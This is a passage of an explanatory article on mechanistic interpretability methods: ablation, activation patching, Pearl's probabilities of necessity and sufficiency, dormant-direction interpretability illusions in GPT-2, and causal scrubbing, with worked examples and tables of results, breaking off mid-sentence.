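# Joint tests of necessity and sufficiency for subspaces in neural networks

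## What does it mean for a subspace to be necessary or sufficient for a behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains how a neural network produces its outputs by inspecting and altering the numbers it computes along the way. Researchers in this field often claim that a behaviour depends on a particular part of the network's internal state, and they test such claims in two ways. They call the part necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if copying it into a run on a different input makes the behaviour appear there too. A part can pass one test and fail the other, so some methods use a joint criterion, which is a test, score or training objective that requires both at once.

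English subject–verb agreement is a convenient example. "The key to the cabinets" takes "is", while "The keys to the cabinet" takes "are". Language models usually choose the correct verb, even when the noun just before the verb differs in number from the subject, so something inside them must carry the subject's number to the position where they predict the verb. Several groups have claimed that a single direction, or a handful of directions, does this.

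### Directions, subspaces and projections

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the activations at one position form a running sum called the residual stream. Every component adds its output vector to the sum, and the model converts the final total into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used this additivity to measure what each component of Google's Gemma 2B contributes to the choice of verb. They found one attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) whose output separates singular from plural subjects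 along a single axis.

A direction is a vector p of length one. The product pᵀh is the coordinate of the activation h along that direction, a number that might be positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. A subspace is spanned by k such directions at right angles to one another, which form the columns of a matrix P. The vector PPᵀh is the part of h inside the subspace, and h − PPᵀh is the rest of h, which lies in the complement.

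How P is found is a separate question from whether it passes any test. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, fitted a linear classifier to singular-subject and plural-subject activations in BERT, an older model that fills in masked words. They took the classifier's weights as the first direction, removed that direction from the data, and fitted another classifier, repeating the process to find up to eight directions out of 768. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for directions along which activations vary a lot and to which the output is sensitive. For agreement, this method found one direction in each of six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

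### Removal and transfer

Ablation replaces part of an activation with a value that carries no task information. The simplest version for a subspace sets its coordinates to zero:

h_ablated = h − PPᵀh

Patching, also known as an interchange intervention, needs two runs. The base run is the one the researcher alters, and the source run supplies the replacement:

h_patched = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

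Patching replaces the base activation's coordinates in the subspace with the source's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In a two-dimensional example, let the subspace be the line along p = (0.6, 0.8). A plural base run has h = (2, 1), whose coordinate along p is 2, and a singular source run has h = (−3, 1), whose coordinate is −1. Ablation changes the base activation to (0.8, −0.6), whose coordinate along p is 0. Patching changes it to (0.2, −1.4), whose coordinate is −1. Both interventions leave the base activation's coordinate along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) at 1.

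For subject-verb agreement, removal takes the number coordinate out of a run on "The keys to the cabinet". If the direction is necessary, the model no longer reliably picks "are". Transfer copies the number coordinate from the original run into a run on "The key to the cabinet". If the direction is sufficient, the model switches from "is" to "are".

Hao and Linzen use one formula, h − αPPᵀh, for both erasure and reversal. Setting α = 1 makes the coordinates in the subspace zero, and setting α = 2 reverses their signs. Reversal stands in for patching, but its new coordinates are calculated rather than taken from a real sentence. Erasure should bring the accuracy of verb choice to about 50%, and reversal should bring it to about 0%. At BERT's eighth layer, the model chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time before the intervention and the wrong one 84.6% of the time after a reversal at every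 token position. That result used eight directions and α = 5, so the coordinates changed sign and became four times as large. The intervention was still selective, since BERT predicted words other than nouns and verbs as well as before when it was applied to them. Applying it along eight random directions instead multiplied BERT's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8 on average.

### Noising and denoising

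Activation patching copies activations between a model's runs on a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt. The model shows the behaviour of interest on the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt usually differs by a small change that alters the right answer. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run, and noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat a denoising patch that restores the behaviour as evidence of sufficiency, and a noising patch that breaks it as evidence of necessity.

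In denoising, the patch is the only part of the corrupted run that comes from the clean prompt, so if the clean answer returns, the patch was enough to restore it. In noising, everything outside the patch comes from the clean prompt, so if the clean answer fails, the rest of the run could not produce it alone. "Enough" here means enough to supply the difference between the prompts. For example, the model predicts a verb after both "The key" and "The keys", so a patch between them cannot locate whatever produces that prediction.

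A little algebra connects the two procedures:

h_corrupted + PPᵀ(h_clean − h_corrupted) = h_clean + (I − PPᵀ)(h_corrupted − h_clean)

Denoising a subspace therefore yields the same vector as noising its complement. If all the information that distinguishes the prompts passes through this one site, a subspace is sufficient exactly when its complement is not necessary. This does not determine whether the subspace itself is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. A common reason is that the network holds redundant copies of the same information.

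Showing that a part of a network is sufficient can also reveal less than it seems to, because the part may simply be a late bottleneck with most of the computation upstream of it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because the neuron's clean value already includes the information the head copied. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words.

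### Measuring the effect

The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Ferrando and Costa-jussà compare the logits of "has" and "have". Schiffman subtracts the logits of "is" and "was" from those of "are" and "were". Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and a denoising patch raises the corrupted run to +2. The patch has recovered four units of the five-unit gap, or 80% of the effect.

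Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure more than the alternatives because it captures partial effects that a count of right answers would miss, it is close to linear in the residual stream, and anything that raises both verbs' scores equally cancels out. But the difference can improve even when a patch transfers no information about grammatical number. The wrong verb starts with a high score in a corrupted run, and a patch that merely damages the model will lower that score. They advise also looking at the two verbs' scores separately.

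Schiffman converts the verb scores into an AUC, the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher plural-verb score than a singular prompt does. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal. Three of the six models scored as follows.

| Model | Intact | Only the direction kept | Direction removed | Direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.911 | 0.994 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
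| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.209 | 0.092 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.213 | 0.076 |

Schiffman concludes that the direction is both necessary and sufficient. But removing it pushes agreement well below chance, so the complement still carries number information, which favours the wrong verb form. Keeping only the direction produces better agreement than the intact model. The prompts are a likely explanation, because they pair each subject with a distracting noun of the opposite number ("key" with "cabinets"), and the complement may hold the distractor's number. Schiffman warns that passing both tests does not show that the complement is free of task information. In the same experiments, the unembedding direction, which comes from the matrix that turns activations into logits, was sufficient but not necessary.

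### Relative to what?

Whether a subspace is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour depends on choices the experimenter makes. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) define both terms for explanations of machine-learning models in general, relative to a particular output function and a particular distribution of inputs. They accept a factor as sufficient only above a threshold τ that the user picks. For activations, the experimenter must also choose the value that replaces the original one.

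Changing only the dataset can reverse the conclusion about whether a subspace is necessary. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only the word "author" marks the number of the subject, and Hao and Linzen reduced BERT's accuracy to nearly zero by intervening at that word in the early layers. The same intervention had no effect in "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where the verb "admires" also marks the subject's number.

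Choosing a replacement value is also difficult because the absence of a signal may itself carry information. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations into features, on the small model Pythia-70M. Removing the plural features from plural subjects made the model produce singular verbs. The singular features were less effective in the corresponding test. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks plurals and treats an unmarked noun as singular. If so, removing the plural features does not leave the model undecided, and an experimenter would be wrong to expect it to choose between singular and plural verbs at random.

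Necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree. A subspace is called "necessary" when removing it lowers performance enough, and the number of directions counted depends on the cut-off. Schiffman trained small networks on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and counted directions in order of importance. Keeping ten directions on average held accuracy within 0.001 of the original, but reducing accuracy to about twice the rate of random guessing required removing 18.

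### Pearl's three probabilities

Causal theory had a joint measure of necessity and sufficiency before interpretability used one. Pearl defined three probabilities in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), partly with lawsuits in mind, since a court must decide whether the defendant's action more probably than not caused the damage. Tian and Pearl (2013) state them for a cause X and an effect Y that are each either true or false, in a paper dating from 2000 that is also titled *Probabilities of Causation*. Here x and y mean that X and Y are true, x′ and y′ mean that they are false, and a subscript means that someone has set X to that value.

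- Probability of necessity: PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y). Among cases where cause and effect both occurred, how often would the effect have failed without the cause?
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(yₓ | x′, y′). Among cases where neither occurred, how often would the cause have produced the effect?
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(yₓ, y′ₓ′). How often would the effect follow the cause both ways?

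Let x be "the number coordinate is plural" and y be "the plural verb scores higher". PN starts with a plural run and changes the coordinate, as noising does. PS starts with a singular run and inserts the plural coordinate, as denoising does. As an example with invented counts, suppose we test two candidate directions on 100 prompts, running each prompt once with the coordinate set to plural and once with it set to singular. Suppose also that a prompt's original coordinate is unrelated to how it responds to these settings.

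| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts where the verb follows the coordinate | 35 | 35 |
| Prompts with a plural verb either way | 60 | 5 |
| Prompts with a singular verb either way | 5 | 60 |
| PN | 35/95 = 0.37 | 35/40 = 0.88 |
| PS | 35/40 = 0.88 | 35/95 = 0.37 |
| PNS | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Direction A is largely sufficient but mostly unnecessary, because 60 prompts yield a plural verb whatever happens to it. Direction B is largely necessary but mostly insufficient. The joint quantity, PNS, is the same for both, so we can't tell from a low PNS which condition failed. Tian and Pearl give the exact relation as PNS = P(x, y)·PN + P(x′, y′)·PS.

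Nobody can observe the same person both exposed and unexposed, so much of Tian and Pearl's paper derives bounds on the three quantities from incomplete data. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives such bounds for causes and effects with more than two values. With a network, however, a researcher can run the same prompt under both settings and count the responses directly.

Watson and colleagues define both terms differently from Pearl. They measure sufficiency as the share of cases with the factor that also have the outcome, and necessity as the share of cases with the outcome that also have the factor. If half the runs have the coordinate set to plural, direction A scores 0.95 for sufficiency and 0.61 for necessity on these definitions. The same counts gave a necessity of 0.37 on Pearl's definition.

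Pearl's notion of sufficiency also assumes the usual background conditions. *Sufficient Causes* gives the example of a fire that needs both oxygen, which is common, and a lit match, which is rare. Both are fully necessary. If they occur independently, the match's probability of sufficiency equals the probability of oxygen, which is close to one, while oxygen's equals the probability of a lit match, which is close to zero. Denoising resembles striking the match in an ordinary room, because the patch can combine with whatever the corrupted run already supplies. Schiffman's test of keeping only the direction is stricter, because it replaces the rest of the activation with an average value. A direction could therefore be sufficient under denoising but fail Schiffman's test.

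## Why can ablation and patching point to different subspaces?

Ablation and patching can identify different subspaces for the same behaviour in the same network, even when both are done correctly. This can happen for three reasons. First, later parts of the network may need either just one of several signals or all of them. Second, even with a single signal, the two methods change the output by different amounts. Third, patching can produce activations that no ordinary input produces, so a direction may affect the output only during the experiment.

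### Redundancy and conjunction

Suppose two components each output 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and a later component combines their outputs, a and b, into a plural-verb signal. If it computes max(a, b), either component alone can produce the signal, but if it computes min(a, b), both must output 1. The clean prompt is plural and the corrupted prompt is singular.

| | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
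|---|---|---|
| Clean run | max(1, 1) = 1 | min(1, 1) = 1 |
| Clean run, a removed | max(0, 1) = 1 | min(0, 1) = 0 |
| Corrupted run | max(0, 0) = 0 | min(0, 0) = 0 |
| Corrupted run, clean a patched in | max(1, 0) = 1 | min(1, 0) = 0 |

With max, removing a changes nothing and patching it restores the plural signal, so a is sufficient but not necessary. With min, a is necessary but not sufficient. The same is true of b. The smallest set of components that passes the patching test therefore has one component under max and two under min. For ablation, the smallest set has two components under max and one under min.

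The conflict arises because the researcher tests the components separately. If a and b were two coordinates of the same activation and always rose and fell together, the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 would capture both. Removing this direction from (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), and patching its value from (1, 1) into (0, 0) gives (1, 1). But redundant components can also be in different layers or at different token positions, and then no subspace of a single activation contains both.

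Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same pattern using OR and AND gates. They expect OR-like behaviour from components that work in parallel and AND-like behaviour where one component depends on another. The neuron in their "Nobel Peace" circuit acts as an AND gate because it needs both the head's copy of "Nobel" and the word "Peace". If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, noising the head breaks the answer, but denoising it restores only "Nobel", so the answer does not return. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", denoising the head is enough to restore the answer because the head's output is the only missing input.

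Noising also identifies all of this circuit, while denoising identifies only a cross-section of it. Heimersheim and Nanda consider patching individual connections instead of whole components. Denoising two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to restore "Prize". To keep "Prize" while noising everything else, a researcher has to leave those two connections clean and also the one from the head to the neuron.

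Redundancy sometimes appears only after an ablation, when later components compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. A well-studied case is indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom reached the park, Tom handed the ball to" with "Anna", the name that appears only once. In GPT-2 Small, attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the end of the sentence. If a researcher ablates one of them, a backup head that normally contributes little does the copying instead. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this compensation tends to be partial, citing a figure of about 70% from the paper that introduced the term "Hydra effect" for this behaviour. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 3 units to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.9, so the ablation would greatly understate the head's usual contribution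 but not hide it.

### A contrast and a level

Ablation and patching can disagree even when nothing in the network compensates. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out why for a simplified network whose final activation is a sum:

F(x) = F₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢ(x)vᵢ

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and αᵢ(x) is its coefficient on input x. Khemais calls the pair a carrier. F₀ is the rest of the computation, which the experiment does not change. The network's decision depends on the sign of a score, s(x) = ψ(F(x)) + b, where ψ is a linear function and b is a constant. For verb agreement, the score could be the logit difference between the plural and singular verbs. One unit of vᵢ adds βᵢ = ψ(vᵢ) to the score.

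Let x_A be a source input with a positive score and x_B a base input with a negative one. Khemais's Theorem 2, the patching–ablation dissociation theorem, gives the effect of each intervention on the base run's score:

- Patching carrier i from the source run changes the score by βᵢ(αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B)).
- Ablating carrier i changes the score by −βᵢαᵢ(x_B).

Either intervention flips the decision if it changes the score enough to make it positive. Patching measures the difference in a carrier's coefficient between two runs, while ablation measures the coefficient in the base run alone. Neither effect limits the size of the other, because the source coefficient αᵢ(x_A) appears only in the patching formula and can take any value. If the coefficient is 5 in both runs, patching does nothing and ablation changes the score by −5βᵢ. If it is 0 in the base run and 5 in the source run, ablation does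 nothing and patching changes the score by 5βᵢ.

Both formulas have the form βᵢ(c − αᵢ(x_B)), where the replacement value c is zero for ablation and the source's coefficient for patching. Khemais ablates by editing weights rather than activations, but this does not explain why the two results differ, because Khemais proves that, for a single component, removing a direction from the output weights has the same effect on everything downstream as removing it from the activation.

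Patching can succeed where ablation fails. Khemais constructs an example in which every carrier has β = 1 and a coefficient of −0.5 in the base run and 1 in the source run. The base score is −1. Patching any one carrier adds 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and flips the decision. Ablating any one carrier adds only 0.5, which raises the score to −0.5 and doesn't change the decision.

Khemais uses two or more carriers and attributes the result to redundancy. But the same numbers also fit a single carrier if b = −0.5, which makes the base score −1 and the source score 0.5. Ablation then fails to flip the decision because the constant b already favours the base answer. A model that treats unmarked nouns as singular, as Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest Pythia-70M does, would behave like this. If the singular signal were removed from a singular sentence, the singular verb would still score higher,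 while patching in the plural signal would change the verb to plural.

Khemais tested the prediction on a small transformer trained on an artificial recall task. Each prompt listed three key–value pairs, then a marker and one more token. Depending on the marker, that token was either the key to look up or a fixed substitute for it. Khemais patched only the output of the first layer's MLP (a block that processes each token position separately) between the two formats. This flipped the answer 85% of the time and, in the median case, moved the score 104% of the way to the source run's score. After Khemais removed the corresponding directions from the weights, the network still answered 57% of the prompts correctly.

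Ablating the site causes errors on 43% of prompts, which hardly shows that the site is dispensable, so the two tests differ here in degree. The result comes from one network, and Khemais did not repeat this comparison on a second task used to check other predictions. The theorem is exact only if carriers add up and removing one leaves the others unchanged. In a real transformer, removing an attention head's output also changes the input to the MLP that follows. Across 39 ablations in five small networks, the simplified model predicted the result less accurately when this kind of interaction was larger (rank correlation of −0.83). The manuscript has a single author, is dated July 2026 and names no journal or conference.

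### Dormant directions

A patch can also transfer a behaviour along a direction that plays no part in producing it on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, start from two conditions that a direction must meet for a patch to work. Its coordinate must differ between the source and base runs, and later layers must respond to a change in it. They show how to build a direction that meets each condition with a different half:

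1. Take a disconnected direction d. Its coordinate differs between the two runs, but no later component responds to it.
2. Take a dormant direction m, at right angles to d. Later components would respond to a change in it, but its coordinate is the same in both runs.
3. Combine them in equal parts: v = (d + m)/√2.

Patching d alone has no effect because nothing responds to it, and patching m alone has no effect because there is no difference to copy. Now let Δ be the source run's coordinate along d minus the base run's. The two runs then differ by Δ/√2 along v, and the whole of this difference comes from d. Patching adds that amount of v to the base activation:

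h_patched = h_base + (Δ/2)d + (Δ/2)m

Later layers ignore the d term but respond to the m term, so the patch takes a difference that had no effect on those layers and uses it to change what they compute. Makelov and colleagues prove that this effect is strongest when d and m are mixed in equal parts.

Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and outputs the third coordinate plus twice the second, which equals x. The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. The table shows the results for a source input of 5 and a base input of 1.

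| Part patched | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and second together, as a plane | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the mixed direction transfers the output as well as patching the third coordinate does, but patching the whole plane that contains the mixed direction has no effect. Ablation gives the same pattern. Removing the mixed direction from the base run leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, so the direction looks necessary as well as sufficient. Removing the whole plane leaves (0, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Ablation therefore contradicts the patching result only if it removes more than the candidate direction, such as the entire component that contains it.

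### Name order in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in indirect object identification because earlier researchers had mapped its circuit. In GPT-2 Small, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. The name mover heads, in layers 9 to 11, use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, and the earlier analysis found no significant contribution from it.

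The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions that carry the signal. DAS uses gradient descent to learn a subspace that, when patched, produces the output a high-level causal model predicts. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, to make the model prefer the repeated, wrong name. A 100% reduction in the logit difference would mean the model had no average preference between the names, and a larger reduction would mean it favoured the wrong one on average.

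Each direction also has a connected part and a disconnected part. In the MLP, the disconnected part is the part that the layer's output weights map to zero. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations and writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected.

| Part patched | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
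| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name. But patching the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when the researchers patched only its connected part, even though only that part can influence the output. The direction's connected and disconnected parts had lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mix the theory predicts.

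Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since the test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not appear in training. The effect also does not depend on anything the MLP has learned. When the researchers trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the change that its patch produced to the real MLP's output, the logit difference fell even further.

Makelov and colleagues argue that most MLPs in this position should contain such a direction. The name-order signal passes through the residual stream on its way to the name movers, so it also enters the MLP and makes the hidden activations differ. Many of those differences lie in disconnected directions because the hidden layer is much wider than the stream. The output weights can write any vector to the stream, so some hidden direction would influence the name movers. DAS can combine that direction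 with a disconnected one that carries the name-order signal.

### Factual recall

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024), the conference version of the paper, reports a stronger effect for facts. The researchers used 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and trained a direction to replace one answer with the other. Patching a single direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they patched only the connected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the disconnected part of the direction and about 0.4 with the connected part.

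This may also explain why ROME, a method for changing a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that for each of their patches, there is a weight edit of the same kind that changes the MLP's output identically at the patched token. They also found that interventions on one direction closely approximated real ROME edits in layers 20 to 35. Without the disconnected part, these interventions almost completely failed to change the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

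### A direction that passed the same checks

The learned direction in the residual stream behaved differently. Its connected part alone reduced the logit difference by 127.5%, compared with 140.7% for the full direction, and patching the whole stream also reversed the model's preference. (The learned direction had a larger effect than the whole stream, which raises a separate question about what DAS optimises.)

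Makelov and colleagues also derived a direction without DAS, by calculating which change in the residual stream would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. This direction reduced the logit difference by 111.5%, and by 106.5% when they kept only its connected part. Its cosine similarity with the direction DAS learned was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Activations along both directions clearly separated the two name orders on ordinary prompts, so neither direction was dormant. They also confirmed that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the learned direction.

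The check for a disconnected part is less clear-cut in the residual stream, because every direction there is connected to at least one later component. Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as connected if the three main name movers respond to it when computing attention. That definition relies on the earlier circuit analysis, and researchers will not have such an analysis for most behaviours. They generally advise searching in the residual stream rather than inside an MLP, because all information at a token position has to pass through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass the patch.

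### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that directions of this kind will be common in MLPs, but treat them as a fact about the geometry of the network. Inputs vary the activations along some directions and later weights respond to others, and there is no reason for the two sets to line up. A faithful direction can therefore have a large disconnected part too.

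Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the third coordinate of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as truly carrying the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch from 5 into 1 using only the connected part, the output is 1.8. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the check would wrongly reject the faithful direction.

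That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace that the connected part spans, which requires rescaling that part to length one. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example it removes the illusion. The patched activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The dormant mixture also passes the rescaled check, because the toy network has a single output and every connected part points along the same line. Without rescaling, the mixture keeps 40% of its effect and looks better than the faithful direction. So the check cannot distinguish the two directions in the toy network with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's broader point. The limitation is less severe in GPT-2, where an MLP's connected directions span 768 dimensions.

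Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2 Small. They judge a subspace by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. The learned MLP direction scored 4.2% on a task that the model performs with 91.6% accuracy, while their own work on another model routinely reached about 85%. They conclude that DAS failed to find any relevant structure in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because circuits spread a signal over several components. Four heads write the name-order signal and three others do most of the reading, so patching one important component may not change the predicted name. The low-accuracy objection is also weaker for factual recall, where the patches did change the model's answers.

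The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of the network's mechanism. The MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the name-order signal but cancel each other out, and the patch might separate them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out for any particular MLP. They think it is unlikely as a general explanation, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in many MLPs, and because the effect also appears with random weights.

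Makelov and colleagues also admit that in the toy network the difference between the faithful and illusory directions depends on the choice of axes. After a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, the mixed direction carries the signal and the other two axes are disconnected and dormant. Doing the same in a transformer would mean mixing the activations of an MLP with those of the residual stream. They object to this because attention heads and MLPs seem to have different functions, but they concede that the case for calling the direction illusory is much weaker for anyone who does not treat those components as separate units.

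## What does causal scrubbing test, and does it test both conditions?

Causal scrubbing tests whether the information named in an explanation is sufficient for a behaviour, but not whether it is necessary. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) to check explanations of neural networks automatically. A patching experiment usually tests one part of a network, whereas causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. The researcher writes down which parts matter and what information each carries. An algorithm then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies a swap is harmless, and the researcher measures how well the network still performs.

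### Two graphs and a correspondence

A hypothesis has three pieces:

- G is a graph of the network's computation. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, and its arrows show which outputs feed into which components. Researchers may rewrite G in a more convenient form if its output stays the same on every input in the dataset.
- I is the interpretation graph. Its nodes compute simple features of the input, such as "is the subject plural?"
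- c is the correspondence. It matches each node of I to a different node of G, and each arrow in I to an arrow in G.

The correspondence implies only that two inputs with the same feature value are interchangeable at the matching node of G. It doesn't specify how to read that value from an activation. Any node of G without a partner in I is assumed to be unimportant, so its activation may come from any input. Redwood Research takes replacement activations from real inputs rather than using zeros or averages, which preserves the usual distribution of activations but breaks their link to the right answer.

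The algorithm works backwards from the output. To compute a node, it needs a value for each of the node's inputs. If the hypothesis names an input, the algorithm draws a random prompt with the right feature value and applies the same procedure to that prompt. A node's unnamed inputs all take their values from one random prompt. A single run therefore mixes activations from many prompts and includes every kind of swap the hypothesis allows.

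Suppose a small network outputs "is" or "are" after four equally common prompts: "The key to the cabinet", "The key to the cabinets", "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinets". It has the redundant units a and b from the earlier max(a, b) example, which are both 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and a unit d that encodes the number of the second noun in the same way. Unit m receives all three values but computes only max(a, b), and the network outputs "are" when m is 1. The loss is 1 for a wrong verb and 0 for a right one, so the intact network has a loss of 0.

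Take the hypothesis that only a carries the subject's number to m. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", one run might go as follows:

1. Unit m stands for "does the sentence need a plural verb?", so the algorithm draws a prompt that also needs one, such as "The keys to the cabinets".
2. For a, it draws another prompt with a plural subject. Whichever one it draws, a = 1.
3. For b and d, it draws any prompt, perhaps "The key to the cabinets". This gives b = 0 and d = 1.
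4. It computes m = max(1, 0) = 1, and the network correctly chooses "are".

The network always answers plural prompts correctly because a is 1. On singular prompts a is 0, but b comes from a plural prompt half the time, and the network then wrongly chooses "are". The average loss is 0.25.

### Loss recovered

Redwood's score places the scrubbed network's loss on a scale between two others:

loss recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random) × 100%

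L_model is the intact network's loss. L_random, which is 0.5 in the example, is the network's loss after the researcher shuffles which answer belongs to which output. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), the longer write-up of the method, cautions that the score can exceed 100% or fall below zero and means little as a fraction.

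| Units said to matter | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0% |
| a | 0.25 | 50% |
| a and b | 0 | 100% |
| a, b and d | 0 | 100% |
| The whole network, as one block | 0 | 100% |

Unit a alone passes the patching test for sufficiency. But scrubbing also includes the reverse case, where a is singular, b is plural, and a alone can't produce the right verb. An explanation therefore has to name both redundant copies to get a full score.

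### Brackets and induction

Redwood's first test case was a transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each. The team had already studied it by hand and believed that three heads pass the important information to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 (the first digit is the layer, counting from zero) check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero.

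| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Three heads, without the check on the first bracket | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Three heads, with that check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also specifying how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Also specifying how head 2.1 gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Specifying both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
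| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

More detailed explanations allow more swaps, so they usually score lower. The most detailed explanation tested combines activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. Redwood Research concludes that it is subtly wrong in several ways, because it either leaves out some routes or misdescribes some features.

It is hard to tell from a score of 72% how wrong an explanation is. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.573. By the formula, it would recover 87% of the loss, more than the detailed explanation does. The baseline loss is so high because the intact network is very confident, and confident answers produce large losses when the labels are shuffled. The scrubbed network still retains some information about the brackets, since it classifies 82%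 of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. A few months after publication, one of the developers wrote in the comments that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" meant.

The other test case was induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. In the standard account, one attention head records which token came before each position, and an induction head in the next layer attends to a position that follows an earlier A. Redwood Research tested this account on a two-layer model without MLPs, using web text where induction was likely to help. The account recovered only 35% of the loss.

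The score rose to 86% after the team made three changes. They let the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one. They let two of its inputs, the query and the value, depend on what the first layer writes at the current position. They also treated as special cases three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The higher score is evidence that the standard account leaves out information the model uses, but it does not show that every pathway in the revised account is necessary.

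### Why the whole network passes

To test a claim about a subspace, Chan and colleagues split the activation into its projection onto the subspace and the remainder. If P is the subspace and x is the current prompt, the scrubbed activation is

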